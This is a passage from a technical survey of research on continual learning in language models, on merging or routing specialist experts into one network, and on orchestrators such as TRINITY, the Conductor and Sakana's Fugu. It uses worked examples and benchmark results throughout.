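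A slot's score is its share of the lookups for a new fact multiplied by log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary pretraining text and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. The researchers set N to 1,000. A slot that gets 1% of the lookups and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that gets 2% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log 1 is zero. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

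In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with 500 slots open to change at each step. Scores on a separate set of general knowledge questions fell by 89% after training all the weights of an ordinary model and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Sparse memory finetuning also caused much less forgetting for the same amount of learning in a second test, which used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles.

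This is the clearest evidence that keeping weights separate can protect old knowledge inside one model. But facts are unusually easy to separate. Learning to edit video well might require changing many abilities at once, and the researchers didn't test anything like that. Their model also had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and again reports little forgetting on trivia questions, but finds that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task.

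### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else has written, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, even when both methods teach the new task equally well.

One study trained copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, each on a single skill: mathematics, answering science questions or using software tools. With reinforcement learning, average performance on older tests stayed almost the same while the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, even a small gain in mathematics came with a sharp loss on the older tests. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can.

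The explanation involves how far a model drifts from its original behaviour. The researchers measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task:

KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the trained model's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y, and one wrong answer, Z. The original model gives them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so it might lead to 85%, 14% and 1%. A training set that contains only Y might lead to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is about 0.78 for the first and 3.25 for the second.

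How far a model drifted from its original behaviour explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the researchers could also work out which correct answers were closest to the original model's behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore comes from keeping the model close to its original behaviour, which supervised fine-tuning can also do if it uses suitable answers.

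Reinforcement learning also needs some way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for scores by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's.

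On a test of software tool use, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% when it saw an expert's solution to each. The model then learned tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in sequence. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill quickly declined once training moved on. The scores from this sequence are scaled between the original model's result and the best result by either method, so they don't show how many percentage points each skill lost.

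The model also learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. It answered 89% of the questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% and 80% respectively, so it had learned more than a list of set answers.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. On science questions it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four percentage points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. The researchers think small models are too weak at in-context learning to be good teachers. They acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

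In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra text, so it can teach only what the model can already learn from context. If Patel is right that some skills can't be passed on through notes, self-distillation from notes couldn't teach them either.

### Fast-Slow Training

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) splits new learning between a model's weights and its prompt. In Fast-Slow Training, a second language model reads the first model's mistakes and suggests changes to that model's prompt. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights, usually for six steps, before the prompt changes again. The prompt can quickly absorb details of the current task, so the weights don't have to change as much.

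At the same score, the weights had drifted up to 70% less from the original model than with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. With 32 billion weights, the drift was 78% less on the one task the researchers tried.

The 8-billion-weight model also learned three tasks in sequence, with 200 training steps for each: finding evidence for factual claims, predicting the output of computer programs, and answering physics questions. At the end, it scored 40.6% on the second task with Fast-Slow Training and 20.4% with reinforcement learning alone. But its score on the first task stayed at 44–46% with every method, so the methods differed in how well they learned new tasks rather than in how much they forgot old ones.

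Two standard remedies for forgetting didn't help. The second task's score was 19.1% when old examples made up 20% of each batch, and 20.2% with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Improving the instructions once at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2%, so most of the gain came simply from having better instructions.

Part of the reduction in drift may come from storing some of the learning in the instructions instead of the weights. In a separate experiment on predicting program outputs, the model trained with Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1% with the instructions it had trained with and 25.1% without them. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without such instructions. A developer who uses Fast-Slow Training therefore has to keep the instructions as well as the weights.

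The results also depend on the order of the tasks. When the researchers reversed it, Fast-Slow Training still had the higher average, 53.1% compared with 48.8%, but reinforcement learning alone did better on the last task. In a longer series of six small puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights learned all six with either method. The researchers tested it only on the puzzle it was learning, so these results don't show whether it forgot earlier ones.

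### When old facts become wrong

Most of these experiments treat any loss of old knowledge as a failure. But when a company appoints a new chief executive, a model should change its answer about who runs the company and keep its other knowledge.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on both kinds of problem, using a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Four retrain all the weights, while the other four use prompts or compressed context.

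In the first test, the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology one after another, with 500 examples of each. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its original score on all three. It kept the tool-use score at around 55–60%.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia over three months. Self-distillation did badly because it pulls the model back towards its earlier answers. Its score on facts that hadn't changed also fell, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, did best among the methods that retrain all the weights. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 percentage points above the original model, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second month. Each month's test had only 50 changed facts, so the second month's gain amounts to about three facts.

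Many of the Wikipedia changes only affected formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO ended at about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 for the original model. SDPO, which the researchers group with distillation, did as well as GRPO. There is therefore fairly good evidence that one version of distillation struggles to replace outdated facts, but not that distillation in general does.

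Harrington and colleagues also used a different version of the method from the one Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. Their teacher was the model from the previous stage, and they did not show it an expert's answer. Training on a teacher that has never seen the new fact will work against learning it, so the original method might do better.

GRPO did worse in a third test, in which the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The model trained on the 2015 to 2020 reports one year at a time, and its accuracy fell on both past and future years. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation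 is about 0.43, so each successful answer gets a boost of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, even if the share price rose for reasons unrelated to the report.

Self-distillation seemed to cope better with this noise. Its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while the original model was right about half the time. But the 62% comes from only 50 reports, all from 2020, the only future year left to test by the end of the series. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so the result may have been luck.

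### Short tests and hand-picked data

The largest model in any of these sequences had 8 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 has about 130 times as many. Most of the sequences were also short. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills, and Tiwari and colleagues taught three large tasks or six small ones. Lin and colleagues used a much longer series of a thousand facts, but each step was tiny.

A working system might need many more updates. A model that changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, would go through about 1,750 updates in a year. If each update destroyed 0.1% of the remaining old abilities, 17% would be left at the end of the year. With a loss of 0.01% per update, 84% would be left. None of these experiments could reliably detect such small losses per update. Developers can test each update and reject harmful ones, but they would miss losses in abilities that their tests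 don't cover.

The tests may also be too easy. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that existing tests don't show whether a model has really absorbed new information, for example whether it can combine the information with what it already knew or recognise when it is relevant without being prompted. The indirect questions about natural disasters partly test this, but most of the other experiments with new facts used direct questions.

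Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a more basic objection. He told Transformer that people still have to "spoon-feed" neatly packaged data to the model and work out which parts of it to update and when. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect training data from its own experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

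This is true of nearly all the experiments above. Even in Harrington and colleagues' most realistic test, where agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, the model that changed its weights learned from a stronger model's successful attempts. Its success rate on three-step chains rose from zero to 40%. A home robot that had to discover for itself how to revive a fern would have no successful attempts to copy.

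Some methods need less human preparation than others. Sparse memory finetuning and Fast-Slow Training don't require anyone to mark where one task ends and another begins. Cursor gets a training signal from its users' ordinary reactions, although its engineers still decide which reactions count as success.

In October 2025, 23 researchers met in Germany to discuss continual learning in large models. Their report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, edited by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, calls for tests that resemble real use, such as adapting to one person over time, with realistic limits on computing power. Christopher Kanan argued there that minimising forgetting is the wrong goal. He would rather measure, for each unit of computing power, how much useful ability a system keeps and how much its past learning helps with new tasks.

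Preventing forgetting may not be enough to match full retraining. At the same meeting, Timm Hess presented preliminary evidence that training on data in sequence hinders learning in ways that go beyond forgetting, because the model never sees all the data together. If this holds for large models, a model that forgot nothing could still be less capable than one trained on all the same data at once.

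## Joining specialists inside one network

A developer who trains a separate specialist for each subject still has to join them into one network, either by merging their weights or by routing each input to the right specialist.

### Merging and routing

Merging starts from the change that training made to each specialist. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and θᵢ for those of specialist i, the merged weights are

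θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

where λᵢ sets how much of each change to keep. Researchers call this task arithmetic, because they can add a change to give a model a skill or subtract it to weaken one. The merged model is no bigger than the original.

The two-weight model from earlier, which predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, shows what can go wrong. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 2, and task B has input (1, 0) and target 0. Both specialists start from weights (0, 0). Training on A raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). The starting weights already solve B, so its specialist stays at (0, 0).

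Adding the two changes gives (1, 1), which still solves A but predicts 1 for B instead of 0. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so both answers are wrong. No other value of λ solves both tasks, because λ can only change both weights equally, and the solution to both tasks, (0, 2), needs them to differ.

Routing keeps both sets of weights. A router that checks x2 can send A to the specialist with weights (1, 1) and B to the one with weights (0, 0). Both answers are then right, although neither specialist gets both right on its own. Many routers blend the specialists' outputs instead of picking one. If the right specialist gets a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the model predicts 1.8 for A and 0.1 for B, close to the correct answers of 2 and 0.

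### When merging works

*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) divides a merge's effect on any task into the effect of each change alone and the interaction between the two. In the two-weight example the interaction is zero, and the sum fails only because A's change harms B. Specialists can therefore merge badly even if their changes don't interact.

The experiments made specialists in an unusual way, by adding random changes to a model's weights thousands of times and keeping the versions that improved at a task. They then merged pairs of these specialists for 21 combinations of tasks, using five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. Averaging the best specialist for each task beat the original model on both tasks in only 26.9% of cases. Choosing the pairs carefully and testing up to 50 merges for each combination raised this to 53.1%. But looking for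 one random version that was good at both tasks worked in 49.7% of cases, so merging added little. Training changes a model's weights much more than these random changes did, and trained specialists may behave differently.

Several techniques reduce conflicts between specialists. TIES keeps only the changes that agree with the dominant direction for each weight. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.4 and another lowered it by 0.3, averaging would raise it by 0.05, while TIES would keep the 0.4 increase. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, TIES succeeded in 46.3% of cases. *SMAT* (2026) describes a way to prepare specialists for merging by repeatedly scaling, masking and disturbing their weights during training, much as a merge would. This improved the merged models and added less than 2% to the training time.

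Specialists become much harder to merge when they have trained for longer. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) made specialists in maths, code, tool use and safety from a model with 7 billion weights that averaged 31.3 on their tests. Merging specialists that had gone through post-training alone raised the average to 36.9. When the specialists had also gone through continued pretraining, the merged model scored only 6.5, probably because their weights had moved too far apart.

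### Experts that train together

An ordinary mixture of experts uses routing, but its experts are not independent specialists. They train together on all the data, and the router chooses among them for every token in every layer. The layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the few experts chosen.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that experts in a standard model tend to respond to things like prepositions and punctuation, rather than to subjects as the name "expert" suggests. A single maths problem can therefore use most of them. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

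They also trained EMO, a model whose experts do divide by subject. For each document, the router first selects a pool of experts, then picks the experts for every token from that pool. EMO has 14 billion weights, with 1 billion active at a time, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered its score by about 1 point, and keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 3. The complete model scored slightly below the standard one on four of five groups of tests, so the separation may slightly reduce performance.

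EMO's experts still trained together, so its success doesn't show that specialists trained by different people at different times would fit into one network.

### Specialists that train apart

Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, combines specialists by copying a pretrained model, training each copy on a different subject and averaging the copies' predictions, with more weight given to copies that predict the input better. *Branch-Train-MiX*, a 2024 paper by Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta, joins the copies into a single network. It places their feedforward layers, which process each token separately, side by side as experts and averages the remaining weights. It then trains the combined network further so that the network learns which experts should process each token.

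That last stage normally uses data from every subject, so a hospital that can't share its records can't take part. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the need for this stage in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text, then simulated seven owners of private data, such as news, code and academic papers. Each owner copied the public model's feedforward layers and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens, alongside the original layers, which stayed frozen. Because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen layers, the experts could also work with one another. The basic method scored 46.7 on average, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training.

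The router is also made of separate pieces, one vector for each expert. Each vector starts as an average of numerical representations of the expert owner's documents and is then trained with the expert. To join the experts, a developer stacks these vectors, and the router compares each token with all of them. The complete model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time.

Shi and colleagues used four sets of data to compare a smaller version of FlexOlmo, whose experts are trained separately, with a mixture of experts trained jointly. After extra tuning of its router on public data, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. Joint training on the same data scored almost 4 points higher, at 51.5, but used twice as much computation. With equal computation, the joint model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3, which was 1.5 points below FlexOlmo.

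Adding four more experts changed most of the earlier scores by less than a point, although maths fell from 50.7 to 48.5. The two evaluations used different numbers of questions, so small differences mean little. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks, so removing an expert may be a way to withhold a capability.

Shi and colleagues tested the method's privacy by prompting the model with the openings of 10,000 maths documents from its training data. The model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen that data. A hospital would probably want stronger protection, which the researchers recommend adding during training if the data are sensitive.

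FlexOlmo's experts may not need to be as large as they are. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of them into adapters attached to the public model, without further training. The resulting model averaged 47.2 across the tests, compared with 45.5 for the full-size version, and had less than a third as many weights. They chose the size of each adapter using the same groups of tests, so some of the improvement may be luck. The best size ranged from rank 16 for creative writing to rank 2,048 for maths, and reasoning generally needed larger adapters than factual knowledge.

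### Adding and upgrading experts after post-training

FlexOlmo's experts learned through pretraining. Morrison and colleagues found that the same method doesn't work well for post-training, which changes how a model behaves as well as what it knows. A tool-use expert, for example, has to learn new symbols for calling a program. It scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than before, when the shared layers that read and write tokens stayed frozen, and 46.4 when those layers could change.

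Their method, BAR, therefore lets more of the shared weights change at each stage of training. When the experts are finished, it averages the shared weights that have diverged, puts the experts side by side and trains a small router. It is partly merging and partly routing. They started from a 7-billion-weight model that had already been through post-training and added four experts one at a time:

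| Experts | Average | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| + maths | 38.9 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| + code | 42.3 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
| + safety | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

Each expert greatly improved performance in its own subject, and later experts did little harm to earlier ones. Replacing an older code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other score fell by more than half a point. This is good evidence for the local repair argument.

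However, the final model scored 10 points lower on chat than the original, even though it contained a frozen copy of the original's feedforward layers. Morrison and colleagues say their method does not degrade existing domains, which is true of the added subjects but not of chat.

A model trained on all four subjects together, starting from the original pretraining checkpoint, averaged 50.5, slightly more than BAR's 49.1. This wasn't full retraining, because the joint model didn't start from random weights. Most of its lead came from code, where it scored 59.6, and chat, where it scored 43.2. BAR was better at safety, perhaps partly because the later reinforcement learning on maths and code couldn't weaken what its safety expert had learned. But BAR was also a much larger network, with five experts instead of one, so matching the joint model's score wouldn't make it equally efficient.

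The router in the two-weight example gets the right answer by picking one specialist, but BAR performs much worse when only one expert is active. With four of its five experts active, it averaged 48.2, but with one active, it averaged 31.1 and its maths score fell to 12.2. The maths expert and its frozen partner had scored 55.8 by themselves, so BAR had the maths knowledge but its router failed to select the right expert.

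### Isolating experts or sharing them

These systems added experts to an already trained base model. When tasks arrive one after another, a developer has to decide whether each should get its own expert. Giving each task its own expert and freezing the old ones preserves earlier skills, but related tasks can't improve one another and the number of experts keeps growing. If tasks share experts, learning one task can improve performance on others, but it can also damage it.

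In *CP-MoE*, Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) favour sharing experts between tasks, with safeguards. Their experts are eight small adapters attached to a frozen Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Before each new task, they train a temporary adapter on a small sample, measure how closely its internal activity resembles that of each expert, and then discard it. During the main training, the router favours similar experts, and a penalty limits changes to weights that seem important.

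With CP-MoE, the model learned eight language tasks in each of two orders. Its final average was 50.8 in the first order and 50.6 in the second, while the best alternative scored 50.1 and 51.5, so CP-MoE had no clear advantage on these tasks. On seven tasks it had never seen, it scored about 36 in both orders, compared with about 34 for the best alternative, which keeps tasks more separate. CP-MoE also did well when another model with 7 billion weights learned ten kinds of question about pictures. It lost an average of 0.35 points on earlier kinds, compared with 1.77 for an older expert-based method.

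*Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) presents SETA, a method that uses both shared and task-specific experts. SETA finds the blocks of weights that matter most for a new task. If an earlier task used one of these blocks and the two tasks would change it in similar ways, the block joins a shared expert, which can keep learning. The other blocks form an expert for the new task alone, which freezes when that task ends.

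The researchers tested SETA on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and a series of eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. SETA lost between 1.3 and 2.2 points on earlier tasks, while the strongest alternative lost between 4.6 and 6.3. In longer series of 15 text tasks, many of them similar, all the methods lost less on earlier tasks, and SETA's lead was mostly too small to be reliable.

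Isolation seems to account for most of SETA's success. When the researchers removed the shared experts from the 4-billion-weight model, its final score rose from 49.2 to 51.7. The difference comes from a single run and could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think sharing helped. Liu and colleagues' main evidence for sharing comes from unfamiliar tasks, whereas Siddika and colleagues scored only tasks the model had trained on. Isolation may be better for keeping skills and sharing better for extending them to unfamiliar tasks, in which case a general system would need both.

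SETA's router isn't told which task a question belongs to, but it did almost exactly as well as when the researchers specified the task. Like BAR, it relied on several experts at once, and using only the highest-rated expert cut the score from 49.2 to 32.5. So experts can depend on one another even when developers train and store them separately.

### Tasks that need two specialties

Most of these tests cover maths and coding in separate questions. A system could pass them all and still fail at a problem that needs both skills, which would be a serious weakness in a proposed route to AGI.

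The two-weight model shows why the difference matters. Suppose one linear rule governs every input, and the new input is (0, 1). The inputs for tasks A and B differ only in x2, and their targets are 2 and 0, so x2 must contribute 2. A model trained on both tasks ends at (0, 2) and correctly predicts 2 for the new input. The specialist for A predicts 1 and the specialist for B predicts 0. A router that chooses or blends their answers can solve both original tasks perfectly, but it can't get above 1 on the new input because neither specialist has learned the rule that fits both tasks.

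Large models can sometimes do better. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter on maths and another on code for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. They then tested it on word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which it had to solve by writing a short program. The original model solved 5.9% of them, the code specialist 8.0% and the maths specialist 14.2%. The model with both adapters merged, using a λ for each adapter learned separately in every layer, solved 21.1%. With a single adapter trained on both datasets, it solved 18.8%.

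Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither specialist could. The original model solved 5.9% of the problems, and the specialists scored 2.1 and 8.3 percentage points higher. If each specialist still solved everything the original model did, the two together could cover at most 5.9 + 2.1 + 8.3 = 16.3%, which leaves almost 5% that only the merged model solved. That assumption is reasonable but not certain. If the specialists had lost some of the original model's successes, together they could have covered up to 22.2%, which is more than the merged model solved.

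Akiba, Shing and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They merged a Japanese language model with two English maths models, each with 7 billion weights, and tested the result on 250 maths problems in Japanese. The three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. It solved some problems that all three had failed.

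This is a real combination of skills, though perhaps a fairly easy one. An answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a maths model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong. The merged model had no further training, but the researchers chose its merging settings by trying 1,000 versions on 1,069 other maths problems in Japanese, so they still needed many examples of the combined task.

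Shi and colleagues report a similar effect in FlexOlmo. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and every specialist scored lower, but the combined model scored 70.8. As Pirchert and colleagues point out, though, the specialists took the tests without the public expert they had trained alongside, so some of the gain may come from adding that expert back.

The results get worse with more than two specialists. When Prabhakar and colleagues merged adapters for three different ways of formatting a question, every merging method did worse than training on the mixed data. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) combines specialists' predictions for each token instead of their weights. Performance dropped sharply beyond two specialists, and the system often finished a program and then kept generating gibberish, because the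 specialists predicted different stopping points.

Joined specialists can do things that none of them could do alone, but the good evidence comes from small models and pairs of complementary skills, where one model supplies the reasoning and the other supplies the language or code to express it in. Designing a bridge or running a clinic involves many skills that affect one another throughout the work, and no one has shown that joined specialists can do work of that kind.

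### One shared base

In nearly all of these cases, the specialists being joined began as copies of the same pretrained model. For instance, FlexOlmo's experts come from its public model, and the Japanese and maths models both come from Mistral 7B.

The units in a neural network have no fixed order, which can make separately trained networks hard to merge. Suppose two networks do exactly the same thing, but the first uses unit 1 for plants and unit 2 for dates, while the second does the reverse. Averaging their weights would mix plants with dates and could ruin both. Copies of one model start with the same arrangement and usually keep most of it, unless long training moves them too far apart.

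Akiba and colleagues also tried stacking whole layers from different models, which in principle doesn't require the models to share a base model. The models they tested did share one, and the stacked model scored 36.4% on the Japanese maths problems, compared with 52.0% for merging weights.

Much of the combined model's ability also comes from the shared base. FlexOlmo's public model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and each specialist added only 50 billion. This research leaves Drexler's idea of building broad ability from narrow parts largely untested, because the base was already broad.

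A shared base also limits piecemeal updating, because every expert falls behind if the base does. In BAR, developers can replace the maths expert at any time, but upgrading the base still means retraining every expert.

Specialists built on unrelated base models can still cooperate if an orchestrator passes text between them, because the meaning of text doesn't depend on how a network's weights are arranged.

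## Directing separate models as a team

An orchestrator can direct models without access to their weights, including models that run on other companies' computers. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that earlier worked on merging models, has trained several orchestrators and has sold them under the name Fugu since June 2026.

### TRINITY chooses a model and a role

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with 0.6 billion weights to direct seven larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

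The small model reads the question and everything the team has written so far but doesn't write a reply. An added layer uses the small model's internal state to choose which model goes next and in what role. A thinker plans, a worker carries out part of the task, and a verifier checks the answer. The chosen model receives the whole transcript and adds to it, and then the small model chooses again. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

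Training changes fewer than 20,000 numbers in the small model and its added layer, based only on whether the team's final answer is right. The researchers used an evolutionary method, which creates about 32 slightly different sets of these numbers, tests each set 16 times and moves towards an average of the best. On a programming test, this method solved 61% of the problems, compared with 25% for a standard reinforcement learning method. Each number has such a small effect on the final answer that the reinforcement learning method couldn't identify which ones to change.

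TRINITY averaged 70.4 on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average fell to 67.0 without the three roles and to 66.0 when GPT-5 filled all three, so using several models mattered slightly more than having roles.

Xu and colleagues also counted the questions that at least one member could answer alone. TRINITY came close to that total on three of the four tests. But always picking the right model for each question would reach the same total without any teamwork, so these scores don't show that the team solved problems that no member could solve alone.

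### The Conductor writes instructions

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights, the Conductor, to direct the same pool of models by writing a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a model, its instruction and whether it has access to earlier answers. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to use that answer to write the algorithm in Python.

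The Conductor learned from 960 problems through reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 0 for a plan that the software couldn't read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer. After training, its plans averaged about three steps, with more for difficult programming problems than for general knowledge questions.

When the researchers replaced the Conductor's instructions to the other models with "Solve the user question", the programming score fell from 64.3 to 58.6, but scores on three other tests fell by less than a point. A smaller Conductor, with 3 billion weights, learned to choose the same models but wrote worse instructions and scored lower. Another version could call itself, which let it read the team's answer and plan a second round. This raised its average on three unfamiliar tests from 61.9 to 63.0 and used up to twice as many calls to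 other models.

An orchestrator can therefore be much weaker than the models it directs, but it has to learn what they are good at. GPT-5 averaged 72.2 on four tests when it answered the questions itself, but only 60.0 when it directed all seven models without training for the job. It gave weak models important jobs, such as the final check. Limiting its team to the three strongest models raised the average to 70.0, still below GPT-5 alone, while the trained Conductor reached 75.6.

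These results partly address the concern that an orchestrator would need broad general ability. The Conductor could do without it only because the models it directed already had it. TRINITY even leaves the planning to one of the models it directs.

### Fugu and Fugu Ultra

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two products that customers use as if each were a single model. Fugu, the faster one, builds on TRINITY but drops its roles and picks one model at each turn.

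To train it, the company ran every model in the pool several times on each practice question and turned the average scores into target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r(j)/τ) / Σ exp(r(k)/τ)

Here r(j) is model j's average score, the sum covers all the models, and τ controls how strongly the target favours the best one. If three models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ is 0.3, the targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu can then learn when two models are almost equally good, which a single "best model" label would not show. An evolutionary stage then trained it on complete programming tasks, because some models reason well but are unreliable with tools.

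Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps. Within a plan, each model sees only its own actions and the answers the plan lets it read. Without this limit, the first model's approach tends to steer all the others, and the team loses the benefit of using different models. In longer conversations, the models share a record of earlier rounds so they don't repeat one another's searches. According to Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, the system can also call itself.

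The pool included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't publicly available at the time. The table gives Sakana's scores for June 2026. The last column draws on *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, which summarises the comparison with the two missing models, and on Build Fast with AI for Fable 5's software repair score.

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 and Mythos Preview |
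|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | Fable 5 higher, at 80.3 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | Both below Fugu Ultra |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | Both below Fugu Ultra |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | Both below Fugu Ultra |
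| Reasoning about charts (CharXiv) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | Both below Fugu Ultra |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | Fable 5 higher |

On the report's eleven tests, Fugu Ultra beat all three of these pool members on seven, tied with the best of them on one and trailed the best on three. This is good evidence that a team can outperform its members, although most of the members' scores came from their own developers, who may have used different software around the models. A team can also choose the wrong model for a task. Fugu scored 10 points below Opus 4.8 at repairing software, so always choosing Opus might have been better there.

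Some of Sakana's other evidence is weaker. In one experiment, agents spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774, and the best single model reached 0.9781. This gap is smaller than the variation between Fugu Ultra's three runs, but Sakana AI presents the result as a demonstration that a team can outperform any individual model.

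Early users were less impressed than the scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) collected their reactions. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, found Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow" and thought its results were worse than Fable 5's. Others found it good at reviewing code but weaker at building things. In one user's test, Fugu Ultra made a copy of a simple video game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. The user still preferred Opus 4.8's game.

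That is only one task, and customers can't tell from the listed price what other tasks will cost. Fugu Ultra costs $30 per million output tokens, and Sakana AI also charges for the tokens the models use internally. An answer of 1,000 tokens would cost 3 cents by itself, but 30 cents if the models had written another 9,000 tokens to produce it.

### Different skills, more computation and checking

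A team can do better than its best member because its members have different skills, because it spends more computation on each question, or because one model catches another's mistakes. Fugu's scores combine these effects, but the earlier experiments help separate them.

Nielsen and colleagues tested how much a team gains from combining models with different skills by putting GPT-5 in every position in the Conductor's plans. On average across three tests, GPT-5 scored 68.6 alone, a team of GPT-5 copies scored 69.8 and the mixed team scored 72.9. About 3.1 of the 4.3 points gained therefore came from using different models.

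Much of that may come from knowing which model suits which test. GPT-5 was the best single model on the mathematics test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the other two. Using the best single model for each test would have given an average of 71.0, which is 1.9 points below the mixed team's.

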